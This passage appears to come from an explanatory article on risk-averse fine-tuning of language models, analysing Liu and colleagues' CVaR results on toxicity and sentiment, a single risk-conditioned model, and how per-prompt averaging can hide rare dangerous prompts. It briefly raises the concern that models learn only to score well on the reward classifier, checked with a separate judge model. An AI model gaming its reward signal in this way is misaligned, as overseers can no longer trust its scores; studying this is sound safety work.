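| 0.7 | 0.238 | 0.084 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.292 | 0.094 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

Training at 0.1 instead of 0.9 cut the average toxicity of the worst 20% of outputs by nearly two thirds, from 0.292 to 0.105. The average for the worst 80% fell only from 0.094 to 0.086, well within the variation between runs. The table doesn't include the mean over all outputs, but it must lie between 0.069 and 0.086 for the model trained at 0.1, and between 0.075 and 0.094 for the one trained at 0.9. These ranges overlap, so the results don't show that training on the tail improved the mean.

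The two models have similar broad averages, but their toxicity is distributed differently. Excluding the worst 20% and the best 20%, outputs average about 0.08 for the model trained at 0.1 and about 0.03 for the one trained at 0.9. Training on the tail made the extremes milder but apparently left ordinary outputs more toxic. The 0.03 figure is rough because Liu and colleagues' results for that model imply slightly more total toxicity in the worst 40% of outputs than in the worst 60%, which is impossible if both totals come from the same outputs.

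The sentiment results show a stronger divergence. Training at 0.9 made most reviews more positive but made the least positive ones worse. Compared with no training, it raised the average of the worst 80% from 0.57 to 0.89 but lowered the average of the worst 20% from 0.52 to 0.29. Training at 0.1 raised both averages, but it raised the worst-80% average only to 0.79. The standard deviations between runs were about 0.25, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, these results don't support the claim that tail training also produces the best average.

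### One model for several risk levels

A developer may not know in advance how much average performance to give up for a safer tail. Liu and colleagues therefore train one model that takes the risk level as an input. A small network uses this level to mix several sets of attention parameters, which adds about 1% to the model's size and 8% to the training time. Training uses a version of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with a learned threshold for each prompt and risk level, instead of ranking the responses in a batch.

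At risk levels not included in training, the single model performed about as well as separate models trained for those levels. Its toxicity averaged 0.105 over the worst 20% of outputs at a risk level of 0.2, and 0.083 over the worst 80% at 0.8. The corresponding sentiment results were 0.67 and 0.90. Because these results come from different settings, they don't show that one setting gives both the best tail and the best average. The single and separate models also received similar toxicity scores from a judge model other than the classifier used for training rewards. This partly addresses the concern that the models had only learned to score well on that classifier.

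The training objective averages the worst responses to each prompt over all prompts, which can hide a small group of dangerous prompts. If one prompt in 100 always gives a toxicity score of 1 and the rest always give 0, this average is 0.01 at every risk level, while the CVaR of the worst 1% of all outputs is 1. Chaudhary and colleagues' program instead selects the worst responses from a batch that covers many prompts, so it would concentrate on the dangerous prompts whenever the batch included them.

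Very rare outputs are a problem for both kinds of training because the model can learn only from responses it produces. If a severe response occurs once in 10,000 outputs, a batch of 100 has about a 1% chance of containing one. In the other 99% of batches, the worst responses are just the most toxic ordinary ones. Training on prompts chosen to provoke severe responses would make them more common, but the developer would first have to find those prompts.
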